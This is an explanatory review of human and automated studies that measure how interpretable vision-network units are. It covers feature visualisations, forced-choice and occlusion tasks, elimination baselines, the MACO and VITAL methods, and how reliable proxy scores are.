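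A paper that printed only this article's sample trials as its results would suggest that the images make a unit's behaviour obvious. The opening figure shows an easy trial, but the researchers say in the caption that they made it up and that real trials are often harder. For the instructions, they chose a unit with clear bird-like synthetic images, found a photograph of a bird and a dog on the internet, and placed the squares on the two animals by hand. For the practice trials, they picked the units and photographs they considered easiest, and participants had to get all four trials in a practice block right before they could continue. These choices were sensible for teaching people a task, and the researchers disclosed them.

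### How much the occlusion task can detect

Crowd workers scored 66 or 67 per cent with each of four kinds of reference image. The four kinds may be equally informative, or the task may not be sensitive enough to show differences between them. The results for the blurred photographs suggest the task may be at fault. These images show directly which patch matters most in nine other photographs, which should be a strong hint, yet workers did no better with them.

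Some trials may have been too hard, because the program always found a best and a worst position for the square, even when the difference in activation between them was small. Participants did better when this difference was larger, particularly for units in one of the two branches tested. Results also varied greatly by unit. People did well on one that seems to respond to yellow and black, and clearly worse than chance on another. Nobody knows what score a person with a perfect understanding of these units would get, so 67 per cent could be further from the realistic maximum for some units than for others.

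People can also do fairly well without knowing anything about the unit, scoring 60 per cent without reference images. The researchers tested simple rules that participants might follow. Choosing the copy whose square covers the less varied area, such as plain sky, gives 63 per cent. Choosing the copy that leaves more of the main object visible also gives 63 per cent, averaged over three of the authors who judged what the main object was. If the three vote on each photograph instead, the same rule gives 70 per cent, slightly more than the crowd workers scored with any kind of reference image. Without these comparisons, 67 per cent would seem to show a decent understanding of what causes the unit to respond.

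The researchers also measured how often participants agreed with each other, using Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Kappa was 0.33 among people who saw dataset examples, 0.28 among people who saw no reference images, and only 0.14 among people who saw synthetic ones. If chance agreement is 50 per cent, these values correspond to agreement in about 66, 64 and 57 per cent of trials. Two people who are each right 67 per cent of the time, and whose mistakes have nothing to do with each other, would agree in

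0.67² + 0.33² ≈ 0.56

or 56 per cent of trials. So the people who saw synthetic images agreed hardly more than their accuracy alone would produce. One explanation is that people without reference images tend to make the same guess, for example that the most eye-catching part of the photograph matters, and that synthetic images lead them away from it in different directions. The researchers suggest that people are more used to photographs and therefore take more consistent information from them. Either way, the synthetic images don't seem to have given participants a shared idea of what the unit responds to.

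The expert measurements help check whether the results were due to crowd workers not trying. The two authors who served as experts scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers, so more effort and a better grasp of the task would not have changed the results much. The measurements are weaker as a comparison between kinds of image, because there were only two experts, they had helped design the experiment, and their own earlier study had found that dataset examples work better. They also saw the same photographs again in each condition, though this doesn't seem to have helped them, since they scored no higher in the two conditions they did last. Their 4-point advantage with dataset examples is within the margin of error.

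### Objections to the experiments

The occlusion task detected no benefit from adding synthetic images to photographs. Crowd workers who saw both kinds of image scored 67 per cent, the same as those who saw only photographs, and the experts scored lower with both than with photographs alone. These results answer part of the objection that nobody meant people to use synthetic images alone. Olah and colleagues, for example, checked their guess about the fur unit against photographs, and the team that studied curve detectors spent months testing what the images had suggested.

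A stronger version of the objection is that the images are a good source of hypotheses for other methods to test. The results can't settle this, because participants typically spent seven or eight seconds on a trial with synthetic images and had no way to test an idea. A fairer experiment would give one group photographs and the other group photographs plus synthetic images. Everyone would write down a hypothesis about the unit, try it out on images they chose themselves, and then predict the unit's response to a new set. If the second group predicted better, that would show that synthetic images are a useful starting point.

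The tasks are also narrow, as the researchers acknowledge. They cover one network, one way of making synthetic images, and squares of one size, so further experiments are needed to learn whether the findings extend to other networks and methods. The forced-choice photographs come only from the extremes, so the results provide little evidence about moderate activations. Neither study tested unusual inputs such as drawings, where images that don't depend on photographs might be more helpful. In the forced-choice task, dataset examples helped more than synthetic images for experts and lay participants in a laboratory and for crowd workers online, which answers the concern that the result depends on who took part or where.

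The objection that single units are the wrong thing to explain is harder to assess. Olah and colleagues had raised this possibility themselves. Borowski and colleagues noticed that the reference images for difficult units were often very diverse, as one would expect from polysemantic units. This could help explain why every kind of image did poorly in the occlusion task. It explains the forced-choice result less easily, because participants judged the same units in both conditions and were right 92 per cent of the time with dataset examples. The units were predictable enough for that task, but the synthetic images were still less informative.

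Synthetic images might work better for directions across many units than for single units, but neither study tested any such directions. The blind ratings of Anthropic's small language model suggest that these directions can be much easier to interpret than neurons. Colin and colleagues therefore used autoencoder features instead of single units in their experiments on image networks. But they always showed participants synthetic images, photographs and heatmaps (overlays that mark which regions drove the response) together, so we can't tell from the scores how much the synthetic images helped.

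## Comparing whole models, and a control that reversed a ranking

Both 2021 studies used only GoogLeNet, a network that was already seven years old. Researchers have since built much more accurate image models, and someone choosing between them might want to know which has units that people can understand. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) argue in *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models* that the field has spent almost all its effort building and comparing explanation methods, and little asking how interpretable the models are or whether newer ones are better. Scoring a whole model also creates a selection problem, because someone has to choose a few of its thousands of units to represent it.

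### Nine models, 84 units each

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reported the first large comparison. Two of the three researchers had worked on both 2021 studies. Crowd workers did the forced-choice task for nine models, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two of the models had been trained on 400 million images instead of ImageNet's one million or so, and one had extra training to resist images designed to fool it.

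The researchers chose each unit by drawing a layer at random and then drawing a unit at random from that layer. Drawing from all the units at once would have favoured later layers, which usually contain more of them. However, a unit in a small layer has more weight in the average than a unit in a large one, so the average describes a typical layer rather than a typical unit.

They fixed the number of units before the main experiment. They decided that a difference of 10 percentage points between two models would matter in practice, and calculated from a pilot study that they needed 86 units per model to detect it. They settled on 84 (some later papers give 80) because 63 participants with 40 trials each could then judge every unit exactly 30 times.

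Synthetic images were harder to compare fairly because earlier researchers had tuned the settings for GoogLeNet. The best weight for the diversity term varied between models and sometimes between two units in the same layer. The team therefore used a program to find, for each unit, the largest weight that still gave images at least as activating as any photograph. The team made no synthetic images for the two vision transformers, a newer type of model that processes an image as a grid of patches. The only published method added heavy noise, which amounted to a random search, and without the noise the images were unintelligible.

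With dataset examples, participants were right in about 80 per cent of trials for every model, and most of the differences between models were not statistically significant. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and two of them, ConvNeXt and the ordinary vision transformer, were harder to interpret. Participants did better with dataset examples than with synthetic images for all seven models tested with both, so that result from 2021 was not peculiar to GoogLeNet. The study is good evidence that scale does not make models much easier to interpret, but much weaker evidence about differences of a few percentage points, which it was not designed to detect.

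The 80 per cent also depends on using extreme photographs. The team repeated the experiment on ResNet-50 and on a version trained with the larger dataset, taking the two central photographs from less extreme parts of the activation range. Accuracy with dataset examples fell sharply, even when the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile. Accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance. The units that people judged most accurately in the easy version did not reliably remain the best in the harder versions.

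The task would be unfair if the harder photographs showed a different kind of behaviour from the reference images. The team checked the activations of 15 random GoogLeNet units and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster of strong responses. This makes the problem less likely, but a unit with a smooth activation curve can still respond to more than one kind of thing, as the earlier work on neurons that respond to snow and to dogs suggests.

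The researchers released all their data as ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability. It contains more than 130,000 answers, with the confidence and response time for each, and the images that participants saw. Only 76,000 answers passed the quality checks, but the release also includes the rejected ones, so others can test whether the exclusions affected the results. The researchers released the data mainly to help others develop automatic versions of the task. Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units on people would cost about $25,000.

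### Right answers with uninformative images

Some participants in 2021 said they worked by elimination. For example, if the weakly activating images and one of the two central photographs all showed corn, they could choose the other photograph without knowing what the unit responds to.

The 2021 trials without reference images could not show how much this helps, because they left out both the weakly and the strongly activating images. Colin and colleagues kept the weakly activating images and replaced only the strongly activating ones. The replacements came from the middle of the unit's ranking, around number 25,000 out of 50,000, and carry little or no information about what the unit responds to.

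If the task measured only understanding, accuracy should have dropped to 50 per cent. It was 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 (62 participants, 2,480 trials, 95 per cent range 58.1 to 62.0) and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (46 participants, 1,840 trials, 51.3 to 55.9). Under the formula used for the 2021 results, participants found the answer by elimination in about 20 per cent of trials for ResNet-50 and 7 per cent for ViT-B/32.

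So the baseline differs between models, which can change their ranking. The 2023 study had found 83 per cent for ResNet-50 and 80 per cent for ViT-B/32.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with informative images | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with uninformative images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Gain in percentage points | 23.0 | 26.4 |
| Gain as a share of the possible gain | 57.5% | 56.9% |

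Colin and colleagues compare the gains in percentage points, and by that measure the second model takes the lead. The last row, which is not in their paper, takes the earlier formula for the share k of trials in which participants know the answer, and puts the measured baseline b in place of 50 per cent:

k = (accuracy − b) / (1 − b)

Dividing each model's gain over its baseline by the largest gain possible gives 23/40 (0.575) for ResNet-50 and 26.4/46.4 (0.569) for ViT-B/32, so the two are roughly tied. Subtracting the baseline alone favours ViT-B/32 because its lower baseline leaves more room to gain.

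The reversal is also within the margin of error. If the 80 per cent is uncertain by about 2 points, like the other figures, then the 3.4-point lead is uncertain by about 4. Colin and his co-authors also estimated the 83 per cent from a chart. When they ran the same task on nearly the same ResNet-50 units for *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024), they got 78.8 per cent.

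The control shows that nobody can rank two models by a 3-point difference when their baselines differ by more than 6 points. It doesn't show that ViT-B/32 is the more interpretable model. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports the opposite order for the occlusion task, where a vision transformer was significantly harder to interpret than ResNet-50, although that experiment used units from the output layer.

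This matters more for the 2023 study's main conclusion than for this one pair. Zimmermann and colleagues put little weight on small differences, but they concluded that scale does not help by comparing raw scores for nine models, only two of which now have a measured baseline. If GoogLeNet's baseline were 60 per cent and ConvNeXt's were 50, their comparison would look quite different. Running the control on the other seven models, with 63 people per model at the 2023 rate of $2.79 each, would cost about $1,200 in participant payments.

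Some evidence suggests that people rely less on elimination when they have better information. In the 2024 study, Colin and colleagues tried to block elimination by choosing weakly activating images from the same categories as the strongly activating ones, so that both sets might show dogs, for example. Accuracy on ResNet-50's neurons fell only from 78.8 to 76.2 per cent, whereas the formula above predicts a fall of about 5 points if the matching had removed the shortcut completely. However, after looking through the trials, the researchers judged that the matching had only partly worked. The drop may therefore be small because people relied little on elimination or because they could still use it.

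### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that have no wrong photograph to eliminate. In both, participants see a synthetic image of a feature, nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, and a heatmap for each photograph. They then either click where they think the feature is active in a new photograph, or describe the feature in a short sentence and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

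A computer scores each click against a heatmap of the new photograph. The heatmaps come from a method called RISE, which hides random parts of the image many times and records how the feature's activation changes. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower heatmap value than the clicked one, and m the same share for the heatmap's mean value. The score is

0.5 · p / m if p is below m

0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m) / (1 − m) otherwise

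If the mean is at percentile 0.70 and the participant clicks on a pixel at percentile 0.85, the click is halfway from the mean to the maximum, so the score is 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.15/0.30 = 0.75. A click on the hottest pixel scores 1, and a click at the mean scores 0.5 whether the feature is active in one small spot or across half the image.

The researchers call 0.5 the chance level, and an earlier version of their paper stated that random clicks would average 0.5. The revised version no longer contains that sentence, which was wrong in general. In the example, 70 per cent of random clicks would land below the mean and score 0.25 on average, and the other 30 per cent would score 0.75 on average. The overall average is

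0.7 · 0.25 + 0.3 · 0.75 = 0.40

Random clicks do worse on features with a small, sharp hot spot, because most of the image is then below the mean. If supervised models have sharper features, as the study finds, this effect makes their scores look slightly worse and can't explain why they did well.

People do not click at random, though. Someone who understood nothing would probably click on the main object, where features are often active. The researchers could have measured how much this helps by showing participants the explanation for an unrelated feature and scoring their clicks as usual. An equivalent control exposed the problem with the forced-choice task, but they report none for clicking. The new task prevents participants from answering by elimination, but its real baseline for each model remains unknown.

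Scoring the descriptions is less direct. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, gives each description a plausibility score by comparing it with small crops from the nine photographs, taken where the feature is most active. Descriptions paired with the wrong feature average 0.19, and correctly paired ones range from about 0.13 to 0.35. A second score, agreement, measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are. It doesn't use an image model, so it is a useful check on the first.

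### Choosing comparable features

Features sampled at random from two models can be very different, for example mostly animals for one and mostly textures for the other. Colin and colleagues instead started from a shared set of images. They grouped ImageNet's 1,000 labels into 559 broader classes and drew one random photograph from each. For every photograph, they took the three features that contributed most to each model's classification of it. For a photograph of a traffic light, participants therefore judge the features each model uses most to recognise it.

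The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on the final layer of each model. To measure a feature's contribution, the team trained a simple classifier on top of the model and multiplied the feature's activation by how strongly it affected the class score. They left out features active on more than 10 per cent of image patches. Each model had 1,677 trials, covering between 545 and 1,305 different features.

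The design spreads the effort over many features, whereas the 2023 study asked 30 people about each unit. A pilot with 80 neurons from DINOv2 supported this choice. Random subsets of 60 neurons gave an average within about 0.006 of the full set's, while using all 80 with fewer trials each was less stable. The 0.006 understates the error, because a subset of 60 contains three quarters of the neurons it is compared with. Judging by the pilot's other figures, 60 new neurons would be off by about twice as much. More features still seem better than more repeats.

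The team recruited about 440 people online and analysed roughly 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed checks specified in advance. Participants had to get at least four of six practice trials right, answer all four attention checks correctly, and finish in a normal amount of time.

### Six models

The study compared two vision transformers trained on labelled photographs (ViT-S and the larger ViT-B) with four foundation models, which are general-purpose models that others adapt to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images with text. All four are about the size of ViT-B. The scores below are medians, except confidence, and click scores are out of 100.

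| Model | Click score | Click score with other heatmaps | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

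ViT-B beat all four foundation models on every measure except confidence. The gaps in plausibility are small in absolute terms but larger when measured from the baseline of 0.19 for mismatched descriptions. SigLIP's descriptions exceed that baseline by 0.063 and ViT-S's by 0.084, a third more.

Because CLIP had scored the descriptions and was also one of the models being compared, the researchers rescored them with six other image-and-text models. The two supervised models took the top two places every time and SigLIP came last every time, even when a SigLIP model did the scoring. The order in between was less stable, and CLIP's features dropped from third place to fifth with one of the scoring models.

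Participants were more confident about DINOv2's features than about any other model's, yet DINOv2 had the lowest click score and the lowest agreement between descriptions. Comparing confidence with agreement is more informative than comparing it with the click score, because only participants who wrote descriptions rated their confidence. According to Colin and colleagues, other researchers had treated DINOv2 as a reference for interpretable representations. If those researchers relied on how clear its features seemed, this is the danger that Leavitt and Morcos had warned about.

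The confidence ratings range only from 3.38 to 3.68 on a five-point scale, so we shouldn't give much weight to the order of the models on this measure. Confidence isn't very useful for judging which model people understand better, but high confidence isn't a sign of poor understanding, since ViT-B came second on confidence and first on clicks.

Within a single model, confidence can be more useful. Zimmermann and colleagues compared high-confidence and low-confidence answers in the 2023 data. With dataset examples, the confident answers were more often right for almost every model, but with synthetic images this was true for at most two of the seven. People therefore have little reason to trust their sense that they have understood a synthetic image.

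### Scoring against a different heatmap

The click scores are calculated as if each heatmap were correct, but a heatmap only estimates where a feature is active. Participants had also learned about each feature from heatmaps made by the same method, RISE, so they could have picked up its quirks. To check whether the scores depended on the method, Colin and colleagues rescored the original clicks against heatmaps from a second method, HSIC. The two methods mostly agree on the hottest spot. A simulated click at the peak of an HSIC heatmap gets a median score of 89 to 95 against the RISE heatmap, depending on the model.

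The researchers say the rescoring preserves the broad order of the models. ViT-B stays first, and DINOv2 and SigLIP stay at the bottom. But SigLIP replaces DINOv2 in last place, and DINOv3 and CLIP both overtake ViT-S. ViT-B's lead over the best foundation model shrinks from 6.3 points to 1.4. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.71, which is not significant with six models (p = 0.11).

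This weakens two of the claims. DINOv2's last place on clicks depends on the choice of heatmap, though its low agreement score does not. The evidence that foundation models are less interpretable now comes mainly from the descriptions, since a lead of 1.4 points on clicks could easily be noise. An earlier version of the paper said that every foundation model fell below the supervised baselines. The revised version limits the claim to supervised models of the same size, which fits these numbers better.

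### Features that matter for ImageNet

Choosing features by their importance avoids focusing on ones that people understand perfectly but the model hardly uses. But the study measures importance for sorting photographs into ImageNet's categories, the kind of task the supervised models learned from labels. Their most important features may therefore correspond closely to things that people have names for. Foundation models learned from other material for other purposes, and the features that matter most when they are used for depth estimation or medical images could be easier or harder to interpret. Repeating the study with photographs and categories from another field would show how much the choice of task affects the comparison.

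The features also depend on the autoencoders. The researchers trained a second autoencoder for each model with a new seed, and found a close match for only 50 to 84 per cent of the original features. When they restricted the analysis to features with a match, the click scores changed by at most 3.3 points, and the order stayed the same except that CLIP and DINOv3, which had been practically tied, swapped places. This suggests that the seed has little effect on the ranking, but it doesn't test other types of autoencoder, which might matter more.

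Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained three types of autoencoder on DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised vision transformer. They scored features automatically by how well a language model could predict their activations from a description. On a subset of ImageNet, SigLIP's features scored highest of the three models with one type of autoencoder and lowest with another. On a second automatic score, which measures how similar a feature's top images are, the supervised model came first and SigLIP last in all nine combinations of autoencoder and dataset. The study therefore supports part of the ranking by Colin and colleagues, but only on the second score.

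The choice between neurons and learned features can also change a ranking. In the 2024 study, people did about equally well on the neurons of ResNet-50 and those of VGG16, an older classifier (76.2 and 77.1 per cent). When the researchers replaced each neuron with a related direction found by matrix factorisation, ResNet-50 moved ahead, with 85.1 per cent against 81.5. They think ResNet-50 spreads its features over more neurons, so testing neurons one by one underestimates its interpretability. Researchers who call one model more interpretable than another therefore need to state which kind of unit people judged.

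### Correlations across six models

Colin and colleagues' conclusion that a model's interpretability is uncorrelated with its performance is too strong for the data. Across the six models, the correlation between click score and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48, which is not significant, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.93 to 0.54. That is compatible with a strong trade-off, no relationship or a moderate benefit. ImageNet accuracy and segmentation (labelling every pixel of an image) were both negatively correlated with all three interpretability measures, and the correlation between segmentation and plausibility reached −0.77.

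The positive findings have the opposite problem, because some may be due to chance. The paper reports 33 correlations between an interpretability measure and a model property, and seven are significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Chance alone would be expected to produce one or two, but the three interpretability measures overlap so much that the tests are far from independent. After a strict correction for 33 tests, only the correlation between plausibility and locality would remain significant. Locality is how far a feature's activation is concentrated in a small part of the image.

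Locality is a believable explanation, since a sharp hot spot shows people where to look. It also correlates with click scores (0.91), but the same RISE heatmaps determine the locality measure, the hints participants see and the answers used to score their clicks. The link with descriptions is better evidence, because plausibility scores barely change when the judge sees whole photographs instead of crops chosen with the heatmaps.

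Zimmermann and colleagues also tested whether units with more concentrated activations were easier for people, but their 2023 data showed no reliable relationship within any of the seven models they checked. They studied neurons and used a different task and measure of concentration, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. But comparing dozens of units within one model holds the architecture and training data constant, unlike comparing six models.

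DINOv3 suggests a way to settle this. Its training explicitly encourages local features, and it scored 8.6 points higher than DINOv2 on clicks, or 7.5 with the other heatmaps, but the two models differ in many other ways. A cleaner test would be to train several copies of one model, varying only how strongly the training rewards locality, then give people the same click task for each copy and measure a baseline for each.

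## Scores computed without people

Researchers have to pay participants for every answer, so the human comparisons covered only small samples of units. A program can score every unit in a network, or every image a method makes, at almost no cost, so researchers don't need to pick a few units. But a computed score is only a proxy for human understanding, and it can rise when understanding doesn't improve.

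### A similarity model in place of the participant

*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) kept the forced-choice task from the 2021 experiments but replaced the human participants with DreamSim, a model of how similar two images look to people. DreamSim uses several vision networks to turn each image into a list of numbers, and compares two images by the angle between their lists. Its developers fine-tuned it on human judgements of similarity.

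Call the two central photographs q₊ (strongly activating) and q₋ (weakly activating), and the two sets of reference photographs E₊ and E₋. If s(q, E) is the average similarity between photograph q and the images in set E, the program calculates

margin = [s(q₊, E₊) − s(q₊, E₋)] − [s(q₋, E₊) − s(q₋, E₋)]

and converts it into a probability of answering correctly:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α · margin))

The constant α sets how quickly confidence rises with the margin. It is the only value the team fitted to human answers, using 5 per cent of the units people had judged. A unit's machine interpretability score is the average of p over 20 trials.

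The score follows the human results closely, with a correlation of 0.80 across the 767 units in the 2023 human data. Even a perfect score would reach only about 0.82, because 30 answers per unit give a noisy estimate of how well people do. When the results are averaged by model, the correlation is 0.98, but this slightly overstates the agreement. The comparison has 14 conditions for nine models because the 2023 study tested two models in several settings. Some of these settings used harder photographs, and almost any sensible score would predict their results correctly.

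The team also predicted human results before collecting them. From the untested units of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 with the highest scores in each model (0.99 on average) and the 42 with the lowest (0.63 and 0.59). They then tested 236 people, who did best on the high-scoring units, worst on the low-scoring units, and in between on random units. So researchers can use the score to predict which units people will find easy in this task.

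But people can do this task partly by elimination, and so can the program. The margin can be rearranged as

margin = [s(q₊, E₊) − s(q₋, E₊)] + [s(q₋, E₋) − s(q₊, E₋)]

The second bracket compares the two central photographs only with the weakly activating references, E₋. If the first bracket is 0.25, the second is 0.15 and α is 5, then p is 0.88. If the strongly activating references, E₊, were useless and the first bracket fell to zero, p would still be 0.68. People also choose by elimination, so the close match with human scores does not show that the strongly activating references are useful. Reporting the two brackets separately would show how much of each score comes from elimination, and would need no new participants.

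### Seventy million units

Zimmermann and colleagues scored more than 70 million units from 835 image models. They estimate that doing this with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars. The models' average scores range from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet has the highest. The best units score about 0.95 in every model, so much of the difference between models comes from their worst units. Units in wider layers tend to score higher. So do units in deeper layers, except near the start and end of the network.

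Across 835 models, those that classify ImageNet more accurately tend to score lower, with a correlation of −0.54. This is far better evidence of a trade-off than a correlation across six models, although many of the 835 are variants of one another and so are not independent. A bigger concern is that the elimination baseline differed by more than 6 percentage points between the two models for which researchers have measured it, while scores span only 11 points in total.

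The team also followed one ResNet-50 through 100 rounds of training. The score was above chance before training began, apparently because the untrained units respond to colour. It jumped to about 0.93 after the first round, then declined as the network became more accurate. The team guesses that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones that people find harder to understand.

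This matters because they want to use the score as a target. Their abstract begins by saying that "whatever we can measure at scale, we can optimize", and Zimmermann and colleagues had already suggested in 2023 that developers could train models directly for interpretability. If their guess is right, one easy way to raise the score is to keep a network's features crude, but the network would then be easier to understand only because it did less. A developer who trained for the score would at least have to hold accuracy fixed and then test the result on people using a different task.

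*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) introduces computed scores for how clearly a unit's example images share a theme and whether they have several distinct themes. It compares these scores with human judgements.

### How MACO and VITAL make images

Developers of visualisation methods already compete on computed scores. Two recent methods, MACO and VITAL, aim to make readable images for modern networks, where the method of Olah and colleagues tends to fail.

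A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. Olah and colleagues let the program adjust both. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that on a vision transformer this produced far more fine detail than photographs contain. Their method, MACO, fixes each magnitude r at its average over ImageNet photographs and adjusts only the phases φ:

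image = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))

where F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels. People recognise objects mainly from phase, so the program can still draw recognisable shapes, but it cannot fill the image with static. No penalty is needed, and there is no λ to choose.

VITAL, by Görgün and colleagues, doesn't maximise activation. To visualise a class, the program takes 50 random training photographs of that class and records how strongly they activate each channel in several layers. It then changes the synthetic image until its activations have the same distribution. Suppose a channel has four positions, and its sorted activations for the photographs average 0, 0, 1 and 5. If the synthetic image gives 3, 2, 4 and 1, the program pairs the values by rank, so their targets are 1, 0, 5 and 0. The error is

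(2² + 2² + 1² + 1²) / 4 = 2.5

and the program reduces it step by step. An image tiled with dog faces would have many high values where photographs have only a few, so this discourages repetition. For a unit inside the network, the references are the patches of photographs that activate it most, and the program gives more weight to activations that contribute to the unit's response.

### The scores and the results

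Fel and colleagues introduced three scores for images of output classes. The plausibility score is the distance between a synthetic image and photographs of its class, measured in the network's intermediate layers. The FID compares two whole collections of images. It summarises each by the mean μ and covariance Σ of its activations in a reference network, and calculates

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

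Lower is better for both of these. The transfer score is the percentage of images that other classifiers assign to the intended class. The table compares MACO with the method of Olah and colleagues, which both papers call Fourier. The transfer scores in the table are averages over six classifiers.

| Network | Plausibility, MACO / Fourier | FID, MACO / Fourier | Transfer, MACO / Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|
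| FlexiViT | 1,473 / 1,815 | 231 / 250 | 81% / 40% |
| ViT | 1,097 / 1,817 | 242 / 258 | 64% / 40% |
| ResNetV2 | 1,248 / 1,837 | 313 / 318 | 91% / 38% |

MACO wins every comparison, though barely on FID for ResNetV2.

Görgün and colleagues also report FID and two kinds of accuracy: how often the visualised network assigns the image to the intended class, and how often CLIP, the image-and-text model, picks the right ImageNet label. The results for ResNet50 include DeepInversion, an earlier method that also uses activation statistics.

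| Images | Accuracy, same network | FID | Accuracy, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.3% | 422 | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 361 | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 36 | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 59 | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | – | – | 69.1% |

The ranking of methods by FID can depend on which network supplies the activations. For images of DenseNet121's classes, DeepInversion scores better than VITAL with DenseNet121's activations (0.20 against 0.27, where lower is better) but worse with ResNet50's (93 against 79).

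### Is a more natural image a more accurate one?

A program that ignored the network and returned a random photograph of the right class would do well on all of these scores, but its output would contain no information about the network. VITAL does use the network, but when it visualises a class, it starts from photographs chosen by their label, regardless of how the network responds to them. On one vision transformer, CLIP recognised VITAL's images more often than real photographs (68.2 against 64.8 per cent). The images must be very typical of their classes, but this doesn't establish that they show what the network uses to identify those classes.

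Görgün and colleagues tested VITAL by adding photographs of other classes to the 50 references. With 20 wrong photographs, CLIP's accuracy fell from 66.6 to 47.3 per cent, although the visualised network still classified 99.9 per cent of the images correctly. They reasonably present this as evidence that VITAL degrades gracefully. It also means that changing the references can change the picture a great deal even when the network stays the same.

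When VITAL weights activations by their relevance to the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the image shows little besides the cap and its colouring. Without the weighting, it shows a whole mushroom. The VITAL paper acknowledges a trade-off between making images easy for people to interpret and making them faithful to the network's reasoning. Its main results for classes use the unweighted version.

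Fel and colleagues found a similar trade-off in MACO. On FlexiViT, they removed the transparency mask (which fades out unimportant areas), the random crops and the added noise, one after another. The images' class score rose from 5.1 to 11.7, but their plausibility distance grew from 572 to 707. They say that realistic images don't necessarily explain a network well, and that showing a spurious feature may require an unnatural image, which would score worse on plausibility.

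Natural images are still desirable because an image unlike any photograph may activate a unit in a way that never happens in practice. But naturalness does not measure accuracy. A useful check would be to make VITAL images for the same classes from an untrained network. If CLIP recognised those nearly as often, most of the score would be coming from the photographs VITAL uses as references.

### Did the rival methods get the same tuning?

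Fel and colleagues gave the Fourier method all ten random transformations from its associated software library and gave MACO only two. That seems fair, although Olah and colleagues developed their settings on a much older network.

Görgün and colleagues compared the methods less evenly. They ran the Fourier method with MACO's settings instead of its own. They also adjusted VITAL to individual networks, for example by multiplying the last block's weight by 100 for DenseNet121 and the first block's weight by 10 for ConvNeXt. They describe no such adjustments for MACO or Fourier.

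For 90 units inside ResNet50, Görgün and colleagues measured how often a synthetic image activated the unit more than one of its 50 best photographs. The rate was 56 per cent for VITAL, 31 per cent for Fourier and 26 per cent for MACO. The Fourier method is designed to maximise activation, and in the 2021 experiments on GoogLeNet its images typically activated units about ten times as strongly as the best photographs. ResNet50 may be harder, but unsuitable settings probably lowered the Fourier score.

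MACO's results are also hard to reconcile across the two papers. Fel and colleagues report that six other classifiers recognised between 82 and 97 per cent of its images of ResNetV2 classes. In the VITAL comparison, ResNet50 recognised only 29 per cent of the MACO images made from ResNet50 itself. The two tests used different versions of the network and different image sizes. When Görgün and colleagues increased MACO's resolution from 224 to 1,024 pixels, they found the images easier to read, but the network's accuracy on them dropped to 2 per cent. VITAL's lead is large and might still hold up in a fair comparison, but we shouldn't trust the reported size of it.

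### What people did with the images

Both teams also tested people. Fel and colleagues used the occlusion task with 174 participants and 19 output classes, such as peacock and broccoli, in three networks. In a pilot with the original rule for placing the squares, people who saw no visualisations were right 83 per cent of the time, because one square often covered only background. The team therefore moved that square onto another object or another part of the same object.

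In the main study, MACO images multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2 to 2.5. If people without images were right 60 per cent of the time, for example, that would raise their accuracy to between 75 and 79 per cent. The benefit of Fourier images was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that MACO images help more than Fourier images in this task. But the study had no condition with photographs, which had helped people at least as much as synthetic images in 2021. It also had no condition in which participants just read a class name such as "peacock", which might work as well as any picture for output classes.

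Görgün and colleagues asked 58 volunteers to rate how well images matched a class name, rate how well images of inner units matched photographs that activate those units, and describe an image in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. The second task favours VITAL, which builds its images to resemble such photographs. The result on the third is more convincing because nothing on the screen revealed the answer.

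They also gave 42 people an occlusion task. For nine randomly selected inner units, participants were right 95.2 per cent of the time with VITAL, 88.9 per cent with MACO and 87.3 per cent with Fourier. The study design implies 126 answers per method, so VITAL's lead over MACO is eight answers. They report no condition without images, and accuracy in such a condition can be high, as the 83 per cent in the earlier pilot shows.

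### Predicting activations from a description

A written description is easier to score objectively than a picture, because it makes predictions. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), most systems work in three steps. A language model describes a feature from examples that activate it, a model uses the description to predict activations on other examples, and a program combines the results into a score for the whole autoencoder. The second step should use new examples. Otherwise, a description could score well by listing the examples it was based on.

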